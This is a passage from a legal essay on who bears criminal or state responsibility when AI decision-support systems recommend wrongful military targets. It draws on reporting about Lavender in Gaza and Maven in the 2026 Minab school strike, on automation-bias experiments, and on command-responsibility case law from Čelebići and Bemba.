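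Supplier liability is therefore more useful when the user is guilty. Coco thinks Article 25(3)(d), the rule under which the ICC convicted Katanga, could apply to a supplier who maintains an AI system knowing that the client intends to use it for crimes. Lawyers are still debating how far these rules extend to companies, and the ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026) addresses the question for providers of AI targeting systems.

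### Making the state pay

A state can be responsible for breaking the law of war even if none of its soldiers is guilty of a crime. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that AI raises no unique difficulty here, because the state remains responsible through the commander's duty to authorise weapons lawfully. She sees the real uncertainty in the older question of whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule of distinction at all.

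Pacholska tests this view with an invented case. Villagers carrying machetes flee from an armed group towards a military base at night. The base's defence system flags them as a threat, human sentries confirm that they look hostile, and the commander orders the attack. Some lawyers would find no violation if the commander had taken all feasible precautions. Corn agrees that a wrong decision breaks the law of war only if it was unreasonable. Other scholars think the rule is objective, meaning that attacking civilians violates it whatever the attacker believed.

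State practice does not settle the disagreement. Governments often compensate victims of mistaken attacks *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting legal responsibility. Some scholars infer from this that honest mistakes are lawful, but Pacholska points out that governments also make such payments for obvious violations.

The dispute may not matter for target 47. If staff could feasibly have discovered that the record was old, the state failed to take precautions. Lawyers commonly treat an attack on civilians that results from such a failure as a breach of distinction too. American investigators took this approach after a US air strike hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. The case against the state would be stronger in version B, where the commander had evidence that the list needed checking.

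Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposes making compensation a remedy in its own right for what she calls "war torts" (a tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim damages). She observes that errors in data, equipment and communication compound one another. Her proposal suits mistakes with many causes like these, because victims could claim against the state without working out which person was to blame.

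Compensation would help the patients' families more than an acquittal in The Hague would. It could also give the state a financial reason to fix the software. But the state can pay without changing how its commanders behave, and payment does not carry the condemnation of a criminal conviction.

### New offences

Jens Ohlin, an American scholar of criminal law, has proposed an offence of "recklessly perpetrating an international crime". It would let courts that now require intent convict people for recklessness, and its name would distinguish people who took a known risk from people who set out to kill civilians. Of the two commanders, only the one in version B could be guilty of it. The definition would need to specify how large and how unjustifiable the risk must be, or it would face the same objection that led to the rejection of the trial judges' test in the Blaškić case.

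Coco suggests that lawmakers consider going further by creating offences based on negligence, or even strict liability, with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. An offence of negligence might cover version A. But there are good reasons for caution. Chatham House, a London research institute, argues that the gravity of the label "international crime" counts against liability without fault. Fear of punishment could also make people distrust software when it is right. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, and Coco notes that one reported cause was that the crew trusted a computer's assessment too little.

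States would have to adopt any such offence, and it would apply only to later attacks. Their recent negotiations have focused on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, shortly before governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on those weapons, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) called for rules that "reach beyond individual human intent" in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons could leave out software that only recommends targets.

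An offence of failing to take precautions would describe the commander's fault more accurately than any of these. Corn regrets that the Rome Statute has no such offence. The one he outlines would cover a commander who knew that a precaution was feasible and omitted it, or who omitted it through recklessness or gross negligence. The prosecutor would not have to prove that the commander meant to hit a clinic, or even that the bomb hit one. In version B, the prosecutor would point to the test report and the unchecked list. In version A, the case would depend on whether staff had time to check the barracks record before the aircraft took off, and whether the commander knew they had time.

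## How people approve machine recommendations in practice

The wars in Gaza and Iran have produced some evidence about whether staff had time to check an old record and whether anybody warned them that it was old. Much of this evidence comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously, and neither the Israeli nor the American military appears to have published the computer logs that could confirm or refute their accounts.

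### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military has used at least two decision-support systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024 that Lavender rates how likely people are to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

In November 2023 the Israeli military described the Gospel as a tool that extracts intelligence quickly and gives a human researcher a recommendation, with the aim that it completely match the researcher's own identification. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that year that his staff used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, whereas the machine had produced 100 in a day, of which Israel attacked half. Neither statement covers how long anyone spends on a recommendation.

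Almost everything public about how officers approved Lavender's output comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to Abraham anonymously. They said the system flagged up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them right. After that, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence. Officers mainly checked that the target was a man. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and called himself "a stamp of approval".

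The officers' account resembles version B of the eighty-target plan, which had a one-in-ten error rate and allowed 30 seconds per target. At 20 seconds each, one officer working 40 hours a week could review all 37,000 names in about five weeks. An error rate of 10 per cent would mean about 3,700 people wrongly flagged, but this is a rough figure because the officers said the number of names rose and fell with the threshold the army chose, and the error rate probably changed too. Lavender also flagged many people whom Israel never attacked.

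The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement that the *Guardian* published. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It added that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers assess the expected harm to civilians for each strike.

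Part of the denial is hard to reconcile with an earlier public lecture. In 2023 the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that uses known members of an armed group to find unknown ones. He also stressed that people make the decisions. His lecture supports Abraham's account of what the software does, but it doesn't provide evidence about the 20 seconds.

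Both accounts of the review could be true, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what some of them did. The *Guardian* also reported on Lavender, but its story relied on the same six people, so it adds little independent support. The sample check is the most useful part of the testimony for a prosecutor. If it happened as the officers described, people with authority over the whole practice knew the error rate before they approved it.

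### The pace of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes.

Officials have confirmed in general terms that AI played a part. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" to make decisions faster than the enemy could react. Klare (2026) reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

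Accounts differ on the role that Claude, a language model supplied by the company Anthropic, played in Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes Maven, running Claude, as having helped to generate and prioritise targets. Some of this disagreement may be about words, because a "point of interest" can be anything from a lead that an officer researches for a day to something very close to a target, which the officer passes on within a minute.

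Forces struck a thousand targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. This rate does not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target, because several teams can work at once and staff may have examined many of the targets months before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, but he is an informed outsider and gave no measurement.

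Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He warned that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. On this view, people were already making these errors before they used the software, and a faster process gives them fewer chances to notice.

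### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death tolls range from 156 to more than 170.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Air Force Times reported, based on an analysis of satellite images, that the school had once been inside the base's perimeter but that a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school had its own website, and Amnesty International (2026) saw people in front of the building in an image from December 2025. The Public's Radio reported that images also suggest precision weapons hit a clinic inside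 the complex.

American officials have been slow to accept responsibility. On 7 March President Trump said that Iran had carried out the strike, while his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said only that it was under investigation, Gizmodo reported. Four days later, the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reported that Cooper said on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In September The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported that the military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility.

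The Pentagon gave the full investigation to a general from outside Central Command. Egypt Independent reported that, according to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold it until after the November elections. The elections were on 3 November, and on 26 November O'Connor found that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

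### Whether software chose the school

The first anonymous accounts of the school strike in Iran blamed people. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that an intelligence error on the target list had probably caused the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. It added that reviewers who saw only old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, unless somebody compared recent satellite photographs with older ones.

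Later reports made the reviewers look more at fault. In July three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relayed CNN's story, reports that the software staff used to develop targets contained alerts about the problem. According to The Decoder's summary, the *Los Angeles Times* reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the military missed the analyst's note, partly because its computer systems did not share information.

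In October, Bloomberg published the most specific account of Maven's part, citing people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role.

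These reports are compatible. People created a record and failed to correct it, software carried the record into a list of recommendations, and other people accepted the list. Bloomberg's account gives Maven a larger role than the March officials did, but the officials were talking about the cause of the error.

What the public record establishes about the AI system is limited:

- Officials have confirmed that American forces used Maven to identify targets in the campaign, but they have published nothing about its part in this target.
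- Anonymous people involved in the review say that Maven recommended the site on the basis of an old military record. This is the best evidence available, and it remains unconfirmed.
- None of these reports describes Maven as discovering the site through its own analysis of fresh intelligence, or as ordering the attack.
- Whether Claude processed the record for the school is unknown.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision on the strike. This was his own assessment, but it is probably right because American procedure requires a commander's approval. His statement does not show what the person who approved the strike had seen.

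The UN mission concluded that the United States had deliberately targeted the school building (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). It rejected the idea that a missile aimed at the base had gone astray. The mission's conclusion does not prove an intention to attack a school, because a crew can deliberately target a building that they believe belongs to the IRGC.

Accounts of the mission's legal conclusion also differ. Anzalone and Shalev quote the mission as finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States launched an indiscriminate attack. EconoTimes instead quotes the crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The difference could matter in a trial, because failing to verify a target is easier to describe as an indiscriminate attack than as a deliberate attack on a civilian building. The mission is not a court, and reasonable grounds fall well short of proof.

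Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and that the attack was more than a blameless mistake. The satellite images and the school's website support this, since an ordinary search might have revealed the error. The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and extended its use of AI to verify intelligence. This suggests that better checks were possible, although a check feasible in September may not have been feasible for every target in February.

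### What Congress has asked

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent a similar request days earlier. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings in July.

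The questions broadened in the autumn. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-supported decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). On 13 October Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth to ask about the status of the investigation, and requested a publication date by 26 October. On 2 November the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and two co-authors published *Questions for Congress* (2026), a list of questions for defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

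None of this has produced a public answer to the question the House Democrats asked in March. In early December the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported that a lawsuit over the attack had begun, but the case is too recent to have produced any findings.

### How well people catch a machine's errors

Experiments can show what the reports from Gaza and Iran cannot, because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic study in 1999. Eighty students did a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that monitored the instruments and some without. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the instruments were always right.

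The aid was usually right, but when it failed to mention an event, students using it missed the event 41 per cent of the time. Students without the aid missed the same events 3 per cent of the time. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although they had accurate instruments in front of them.

In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants chose an answer, received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introduction to AI could therefore leave an officer more trusting than no introduction, though the study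 compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

Unlike the two studies above, two from 2025 tested professionals doing their own jobs. In one, Emely Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7 per cent of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

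Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. The training did not prevent the errors from lowering scores, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped at all.

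The effort of disagreeing also affects whether people accept a recommendation. In a 2025 study, Jacob Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people a data-labelling task with AI suggestions. Some participants had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong, and they accepted more wrong suggestions than the others did. Military software could have the same effect if approving a target takes one click but rejecting it means writing a justification or reopening a folder.

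In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported three experiments with 1,372 people, who solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI chatbot. The researchers controlled whether the chatbot's answer was right. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Consulting the chatbot also made people more confident, even after its errors. Time pressure lowered performance, while payment and feedback raised it, but the chatbot's wrong answers still lowered it in every condition.

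The rates in these studies are not directly comparable because the tasks and measures differ. Rosbach's experts, who did best, had formed their own estimates before they saw the machine's. A commander who reads a finished target list normally sees the machine's answer first. None of the studies tested commanders, and no participant expected a mistake to kill anyone. That risk might make a real reviewer more careful, but a real reviewer may also face fatigue, danger and superiors who want results.

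The experiments also cover only part of what may have happened in Minab. Automation bias can occur only when contrary information is available, as it was to Skitka's students. If Semafor's account is right, the reviewers had nothing on their screens to contradict the label, so even an alert person might have approved the target. CNN's sources instead say the software showed staff that the intelligence was old, and that staff carried on to save time. Only CNN's version resembles the experiments, and even then, haste may explain the approval better than trust in the software does.

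### The Patriot shoot-down of 2003

The Patriot accident that Coco discusses is one of the few military cases in which investigators published an account of how the crew approved the software's recommendation. A Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, and its descent towards the American battery matched the software's profile for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had a minute to respond. They asked for the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, received no reply and fired.

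Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its investigation in 2004. The investigators found that the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because the programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. They also thought the Tornado's identification equipment had most likely failed. Much of the Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units could have given them.

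The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The investigators concluded that if the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reached a similar view in 2005, describing the Patriot's operation as largely automatic and noting that its operators were trained to trust the software.

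The crew had authority to refuse and did not use it, but they made the one check available to them, and its result agreed with the machine. It would be unfair to call that a rubber stamp. The commander in the eighty-target plan is in a different position, because nobody was about to attack the command post and an hour's delay would have mattered little unless a target was likely to move.

The investigation made public how long the Patriot crew had, what the screen showed them, which check they made and what they had learned in training. Nothing comparable is available for Lavender or Minab.

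### The facts a court would need

Four kinds of fact would do most to show whether an approval involved any judgement.

| Fact | Lavender | Minab strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time spent on each target | About 20 seconds, according to one anonymous officer | Not public |
| Share of recommendations that reviewers refused | Not public | Not public |
| Warnings of error | A sample check that found one name in ten wrong, according to anonymous officers | Alerts about old intelligence and an analyst's note, according to anonymous sources |
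| People who could have stopped the strike | Not public | Not public |

Review time is the easiest of these to misread. A commander may need only thirty seconds to confirm the work of three analysts who have spent a day on the target, while even an hour's review may be worthless if the reviewer just looks at the same old record. A court would need to know how long each person in the chain spent and what information each could open.

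Refusal rates would reveal more, but only if the system's error rate were also known. Suppose a commander approves ten lists like the one in version B, each with 80 targets, and strikes out nothing. If the system errs one time in ten, about 80 of the 800 entries should be wrong. A commander who found none of them was almost certainly not checking, unless the cards contained nothing that could have revealed a mistake. If the system made fewer errors, the same record would be much weaker evidence that the commander wasn't checking. The Israeli military's stated aim for the Gospel is a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the human's. Such a match could mean that the software is excellent or that the researchers have stopped checking.

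The accounts of warnings leave out who received them and what they covered. An alert attached to the record for the Minab school would be far stronger evidence than a general notice that much of the intelligence on Iran was old. The reports do not establish whether the officer who approved the strike saw either one. In Gaza, nobody has publicly identified the officers who received the results of the sample check.

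The public also does not know who had the power to stop these strikes, or how long that power lasted. The officer who approved the list on the first morning of the Iran war might have been able to remove the school until launch, or might have lost any practical chance to do so once the orders went out. Investigators could find out from duty rosters, message logs and the software's record of who opened each target. They may already know, since the Pentagon's inquiry has interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

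## Whether a commander who does not check the plan has effective control

Command responsibility covers only superiors who had effective control over the people who committed the crime, so it matters in law who could have stopped a strike. A commander who approves 80 targets in 40 minutes formally has the power to reject any of them, but a defence lawyer could argue that this power means little if the commander has no time to use it. The leading judgments on effective control concern a prison camp and a militia abroad, so applying them to a target list means arguing by analogy.

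### The prison camp at Čelebići

In 1992, Bosnian Muslim and Bosnian Croat forces held Bosnian Serb detainees in a camp at Čelebići. According to the ICTY, trial judges convicted the deputy commander and a guard of crimes including murder and torture. Zdravko Mucić ran the camp, but prosecutors had no document appointing him. He argued that without one, nobody could show what authority he had over the staff.

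The ICTY appeals judges (2001) rejected this argument. They held that a superior is someone with the power to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, whether or not that power comes from an official appointment. Many armies in recent wars were improvised, and a court that required an official appointment could not convict the people who ran them in practice.

The evidence against Mucić concerned his power in practice. He controlled the guards, arranged transfers and sorted detainees for release or further detention. His own lawyers said that discipline was far better when he was there, and that offenders tried to hide their offences from him. Even his acts of kindness to detainees counted as evidence of his authority, because they showed what he could do.

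The case also shows the limits of effective control. Prosecutors alleged that another of the accused, Zejnil Delalić, had coordinated forces in the area and later had authority over the camp as commander of a tactical group. The trial judges acquitted him because he lacked sufficient command and control over the camp and its guards, according to a summary from the ICTY (2001). Prosecutors appealed, arguing that forms of influence should be enough, the news organisation IWPR reported. The appeals judges concluded that even substantial influence is insufficient without the material ability to prevent or punish, according to *Effective control v. substantial influence*, an extract published by the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor.

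### The signs of control in the Bemba case

Jean-Pierre Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese rebel movement with its own army. In October 2002 he sent troops to the Central African Republic to support its president. They stayed until March 2003, and some of them murdered, raped and robbed civilians. In March 2016 ICC trial judges convicted Bemba, who had been based in Congo, under command responsibility.

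The judges drew on earlier cases to list ten signs of effective control, which Spadaro quotes in full. One is the commander's official position and the tasks he actually carried out. Others are his powers to order troops to fight, make them comply, reorganise units, promote, remove or discipline people, and send forces into battle or withdraw them. The rest are his access to weapons and communications, his control over money, his ability to represent the group to outsiders, and whether he embodies its ideology. The judges found that Bemba controlled the MLC's funds, had the final say on decisions and could set up courts-martial. He also eventually ordered the troops home.

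None of the ten signs concerns how carefully a commander reads what he approves. The commander in the eighty-target plan holds an official post, sends aircraft into action and can discipline the staff, so most of the relevant signs point to control.

Two of the factors the judges considered could help the defence. The first is the commander's official post, which is weaker evidence of control if the commander's actual task is to sign decisions that other people have already settled. The second is whether troops followed the commander's orders. If the commander had struck out targets before and the staff had quietly restored them, the commander's power to refuse would be only formal.

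### A power that the commander never uses

A prosecutor would argue that the power to refuse a plan is control, whether or not the commander uses it. The ICTY appeals judges held that a superior who can prevent or punish crimes is responsible if he "failed to exercise such abilities of control". Command responsibility mostly concerns commanders who had power and did not use it, and they would all go free if failing to use it showed that they lacked it.

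The defence can also find support in the Čelebići judgments. The appeals judges allowed courts to presume that someone with formal power has effective control, but the accused can rebut the presumption with evidence. The trial judges had warned against convicting people when the link of control is "absent or too remote". The commander has 30 seconds for each target and cannot check the information behind the card, so cannot tell target 47 from a real barracks. The power to veto any target is therefore of little use, because the commander does not know which one to veto.

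The prosecutor has the better argument, because a commander can stop a bad strike without knowing which one is bad, by holding the whole list for an hour or sending it back to the staff. Being unable to recognise the clinic affects what the commander knew, which is a separate element of command responsibility. Mucić had effective control over guards even though offenders hid things from him. If ignorance removed control, courts would not need a separate test of knowledge, because every commander who did not know about a crime would already lack effective control.

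The defence has a stronger case if the commander could not prevent the strike by refusing to approve the plan. This would be so if higher headquarters had already ordered the attack for a fixed time and would ignore any objection.

A commander who does not check the plan may still be able to discipline the staff. In the Čelebići case, the trial judges wrote that a superior must be able to prevent *and* punish crimes, while the appeals judges wrote "or". Under the appeals judges' wording, a commander who can only punish has effective control, but a court could fairly blame that commander only for failing to punish.

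### Control over the staff and understanding of the software

The doctrine requires control over subordinates, which the argument about 30 seconds also confuses with control over the plan. In version C, the relevant subordinate is the staff officer who knew that target 47 was a clinic. The commander can give that officer orders, start an investigation or remove the officer from the staff. These powers don't depend on understanding machine learning or on how long the commander looked at the card.

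Delalić's acquittal also supports the view that developers are not superiors, since an engineer may influence every target list without having any power to discipline an analyst or recall an aircrew. Control over weapons is one of the signs of effective control in the Bemba case, but only as evidence that a commander controls the forces that use them.

A commander's effective control over the staff and aircrew does not depend on understanding the software, and it is the same in all three versions of the example. Understanding the software may still affect what the commander should have known and which checks would have worked.

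The staff officer probably has a more immediate superior, such as the head of the targeting section. In a judgment reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, trial judges held that command responsibility applies to every commander in the chain who has effective control, whatever their rank. Judges Christine Van den Wyngaert and Howard Morrison took a narrower view in a separate opinion in the Bemba appeal (ICC, 2018). They thought the main duty falls on the immediate superior, because nobody can effectively control thousands of soldiers individually. Senior commanders may normally rely on the officers below them, but they must make sure those officers can do the job, and support or replace those who cannot.

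Under this approach, the general who approved the plan would be at fault for failing to supervise the section head, rather than for failing to catch one dishonest officer. A general who had good reason to trust the section head would have a strong defence. That defence would be much weaker if the general and the whole section knew that nobody checked the lists.

### When the commander creates the problem

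If a lack of time and information removed effective control, commanders could avoid responsibility by adopting a process that gave them neither. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* raises a similar concern about the Bemba appeal, warning that distinctions based on location could let "remote commanders" shirk their duties. A commander who never examines the targeting staff's work is also remote from it, even when sitting beside them.

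One solution is to look for effective control in the earlier decision to adopt the process. The ICTY appeals judges observed that superiors must have had their powers before they failed to use them. Whoever decided that one person would approve 80 targets in 40 minutes had the power to choose a different process.

Two of the judges who convicted Bemba provide a legal basis for this. Steiner (2016), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sylvia Steiner*, argued that the duty to properly exercise control begins before any crime is in prospect, and includes ensuring that an effective reporting system exists and monitoring whether it works. Ozaki (2016), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Kuniko Ozaki*, likewise described a continuing duty to set up systems of supervision and discipline. On their reading, a commander who adopts a process that gives analysts no way to report concerns may breach that duty months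 before anyone bombs a clinic.

But both judges thought that a commander who breaks this general duty is not guilty without the knowledge and the specific failure that Article 28 also requires. On the day the commander adopted the process, the staff officer in version C was probably not about to do anything criminal. The decision to adopt it can therefore support a conviction, but is not sufficient on its own.

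A court often would not need to go back to the commander's decision to adopt a bad process, because the commander usually keeps using it. Each new list is another chance to slow down or ask for a check, so the commander still has control shortly before the strike.

Responsibility is harder to establish when a commander really gives the power away. Suppose a commander signs a standing approval that releases each night's list automatically, then is out of contact for a week. The commander cannot prevent a crime during that week, and nobody may have been planning one when the commander signed the approval. A charge of failing to prevent the crime could therefore fail, even though the commander created the inability to prevent it. A prosecutor might do better to treat the standing approval as an order, but would then have to meet the stricter tests of awareness for ordering.

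The commander may also have had no choice about the process. If higher headquarters demanded 80 strikes a day and provided no one to check them, the officer who set that demand made supervision impossible. Investigators who looked only at who signed the list would miss that officer.

### What the Bemba appeal requires of a commander

In June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted Bemba by three votes to two, but they did not overturn the finding that he had effective control (ICC, 2018). Judges Van den Wyngaert, Morrison and Eboe-Osuji acquitted him because they thought the trial judges had reached an unreasonable conclusion about the measures he took. They also excluded many incidents because these were not properly part of the charges, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging.

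Bemba had responded to the allegations by warning his troops, setting up inquiries, writing to a United Nations representative and having seven soldiers tried for pillaging. The trial judges found these measures inadequate and thought he had mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image. They listed other things he could have done, including training the troops better, investigating properly, removing offenders and keeping soldiers away from civilians.

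The majority objected to judging a commander against a list like this. Several of their rulings would affect a trial over an AI-generated plan:

- A commander need not take every conceivable measure. He or she may consider the effect on military operations and choose the least disruptive measure that can reasonably be expected to prevent or repress the crimes.
- Judges must identify what a reasonably diligent commander would actually have done at the time, without the benefit of hindsight. The accused must also have had notice of that allegation.
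- A flawed inquiry does not automatically count against the commander who set it up. The flaws must have been serious, and the commander must have known about them and had both the practical ability and the authority to correct them.
- A commander who acts partly to protect an army's reputation can still have taken adequate measures, provided that he or she acted in good faith.

The majority also thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties a remote commander faces. Bemba's investigators worked in a foreign country and needed local help to reach witnesses. The majority accepted that this had not made investigations impossible, but thought the trial judges should have considered how far it had limited him.

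The two dissenting judges, Monageng and Hofmański, would have upheld Bemba's conviction. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sanji Mmasenono Monageng and Judge Piotr Hofmański* (2018), they argued that the majority had shown too little deference to trial judges who had heard 77 witnesses. Amnesty International pointed out that the trial judges had in fact treated Bemba's location as an important consideration. One contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* thought the majority had set the bar for commanders "quite low".

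The judges in the majority did not agree on everything. In *Concurring Separate Opinion of Judge Eboe-Osuji*, Eboe-Osuji (2018) explained that he had at first favoured a retrial. He thought distance could make a commander's guilt harder to prove but could not by itself decide innocence. He would also require a wilful failure, one suggesting that the commander connived in the crimes or condoned them. This requirement would protect most commanders who merely sign plans without reading them, but it is difficult to reconcile with the "should have known" test, and the joint judgment does not adopt it as a general rule.

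### The measures available in version C

In version C, distance would be a poor excuse for not questioning the staff officer or checking the officer's work. Bemba's soldiers were in another country, but this officer works in the commander's own headquarters, and the commander needs no foreign government's permission to do either. Distance is a better excuse for not inspecting the clinic itself, but the staff may have been able to use recent satellite images.

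The prosecutor would have to identify a specific measure that the commander should have taken. Reading the list more slowly would be a weak choice, because target 47 is labelled "barracks" on its card, and rereading the card would not show whether the label is correct. A better allegation is that the commander should have ordered someone other than the nominating officer to compare each entry with recent images and the no-strike list. Another is that staff should have had a way to report concerns directly to the commander.

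The defence would reply that checking all 80 targets takes time and that some might move. That is a legitimate consideration under the Bemba appeal, but it would not justify rushing a strike on a building. The commander could release the urgent strikes and hold the others until they are checked.

The defence might also point out that a validation board had already reviewed the list. The appeals judges' approach to flawed inquiries suggests, by analogy, that commanders may rely on such a board unless they know it is seriously deficient and can correct it. If the commander knew that the board approved everything in seconds, its approval would do little to help the defence.

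After the strike, suspending the officer and referring the matter to military investigators would barely disrupt operations, so a commander who had learned the truth would find it hard to justify doing nothing.

### Whether the crime must result from the failure

The words "as a result of" in Article 28 of the Rome Statute can mean either that the crimes must result from the commander's failure to exercise control properly, or only that the commander's responsibility results from that failure. The Statute has six equally authentic texts. Ozaki found that the English, Russian, Arabic and Spanish texts allow either reading, while the French and Chinese texts favour the second.

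Unlike the ICTY, the ICC judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba in 2009 required a causal link between the commander's failure and the crimes, but only for the duty to prevent crimes, according to the Case Matrix Network. They thought it enough that the failure had increased the risk of the crimes. The 2016 trial judges also required a link, and held that it would clearly exist if proper control would have prevented the crimes, but that the law requires less.

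Steiner would require a high probability that proper control would have prevented the crime, or at least changed how it happened. Ozaki would require the crime to be a reasonably foreseeable result of the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Both relied on the principle that people should not be guilty of crimes they have no personal connection to.

In the Bemba appeal, Van den Wyngaert and Morrison rejected any causal requirement. They pointed out that failing to report a crime cannot cause it, because it has already happened. They also argued that a commander who does nothing leaves the existing risk unchanged. Before Eboe-Osuji published his opinion, Sadat (2018), in *Leila Sadat on Bemba Gombo reversal*, counted two appeals judges in favour of a causal requirement and two against. The joint judgment left the question open.

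The argument about unchanged risk is persuasive if the commander inherited a danger and failed to reduce it. It is weaker if the commander replaced a careful review with a 40-minute approval, because that decision made mistakes and misconduct harder to catch. A causal link may therefore be easiest to prove against commanders whose own decisions caused their lack of control.

In version C, the result depends on which check the prosecutor thinks was missing. Suppose the commander should have had staff re-examine 10 of the 80 targets at random. The sample would have had only a 12.5 per cent chance of including target 47. The possibility of a check might have deterred the officer, but a prosecutor could hardly prove by how much. If instead the commander should have had every target compared with recent images, and these clearly showed a clinic, the check would very probably have prevented the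 strike.

The table below compares the tests for the ten-target sample and for a commander who learns the truth after the strike and keeps quiet. It covers only the causal link, and the prosecutor would still have to prove the other elements.

| Position | Required link | Not checking ten targets | Keeping quiet after the strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICTY | None | No obstacle | No obstacle |
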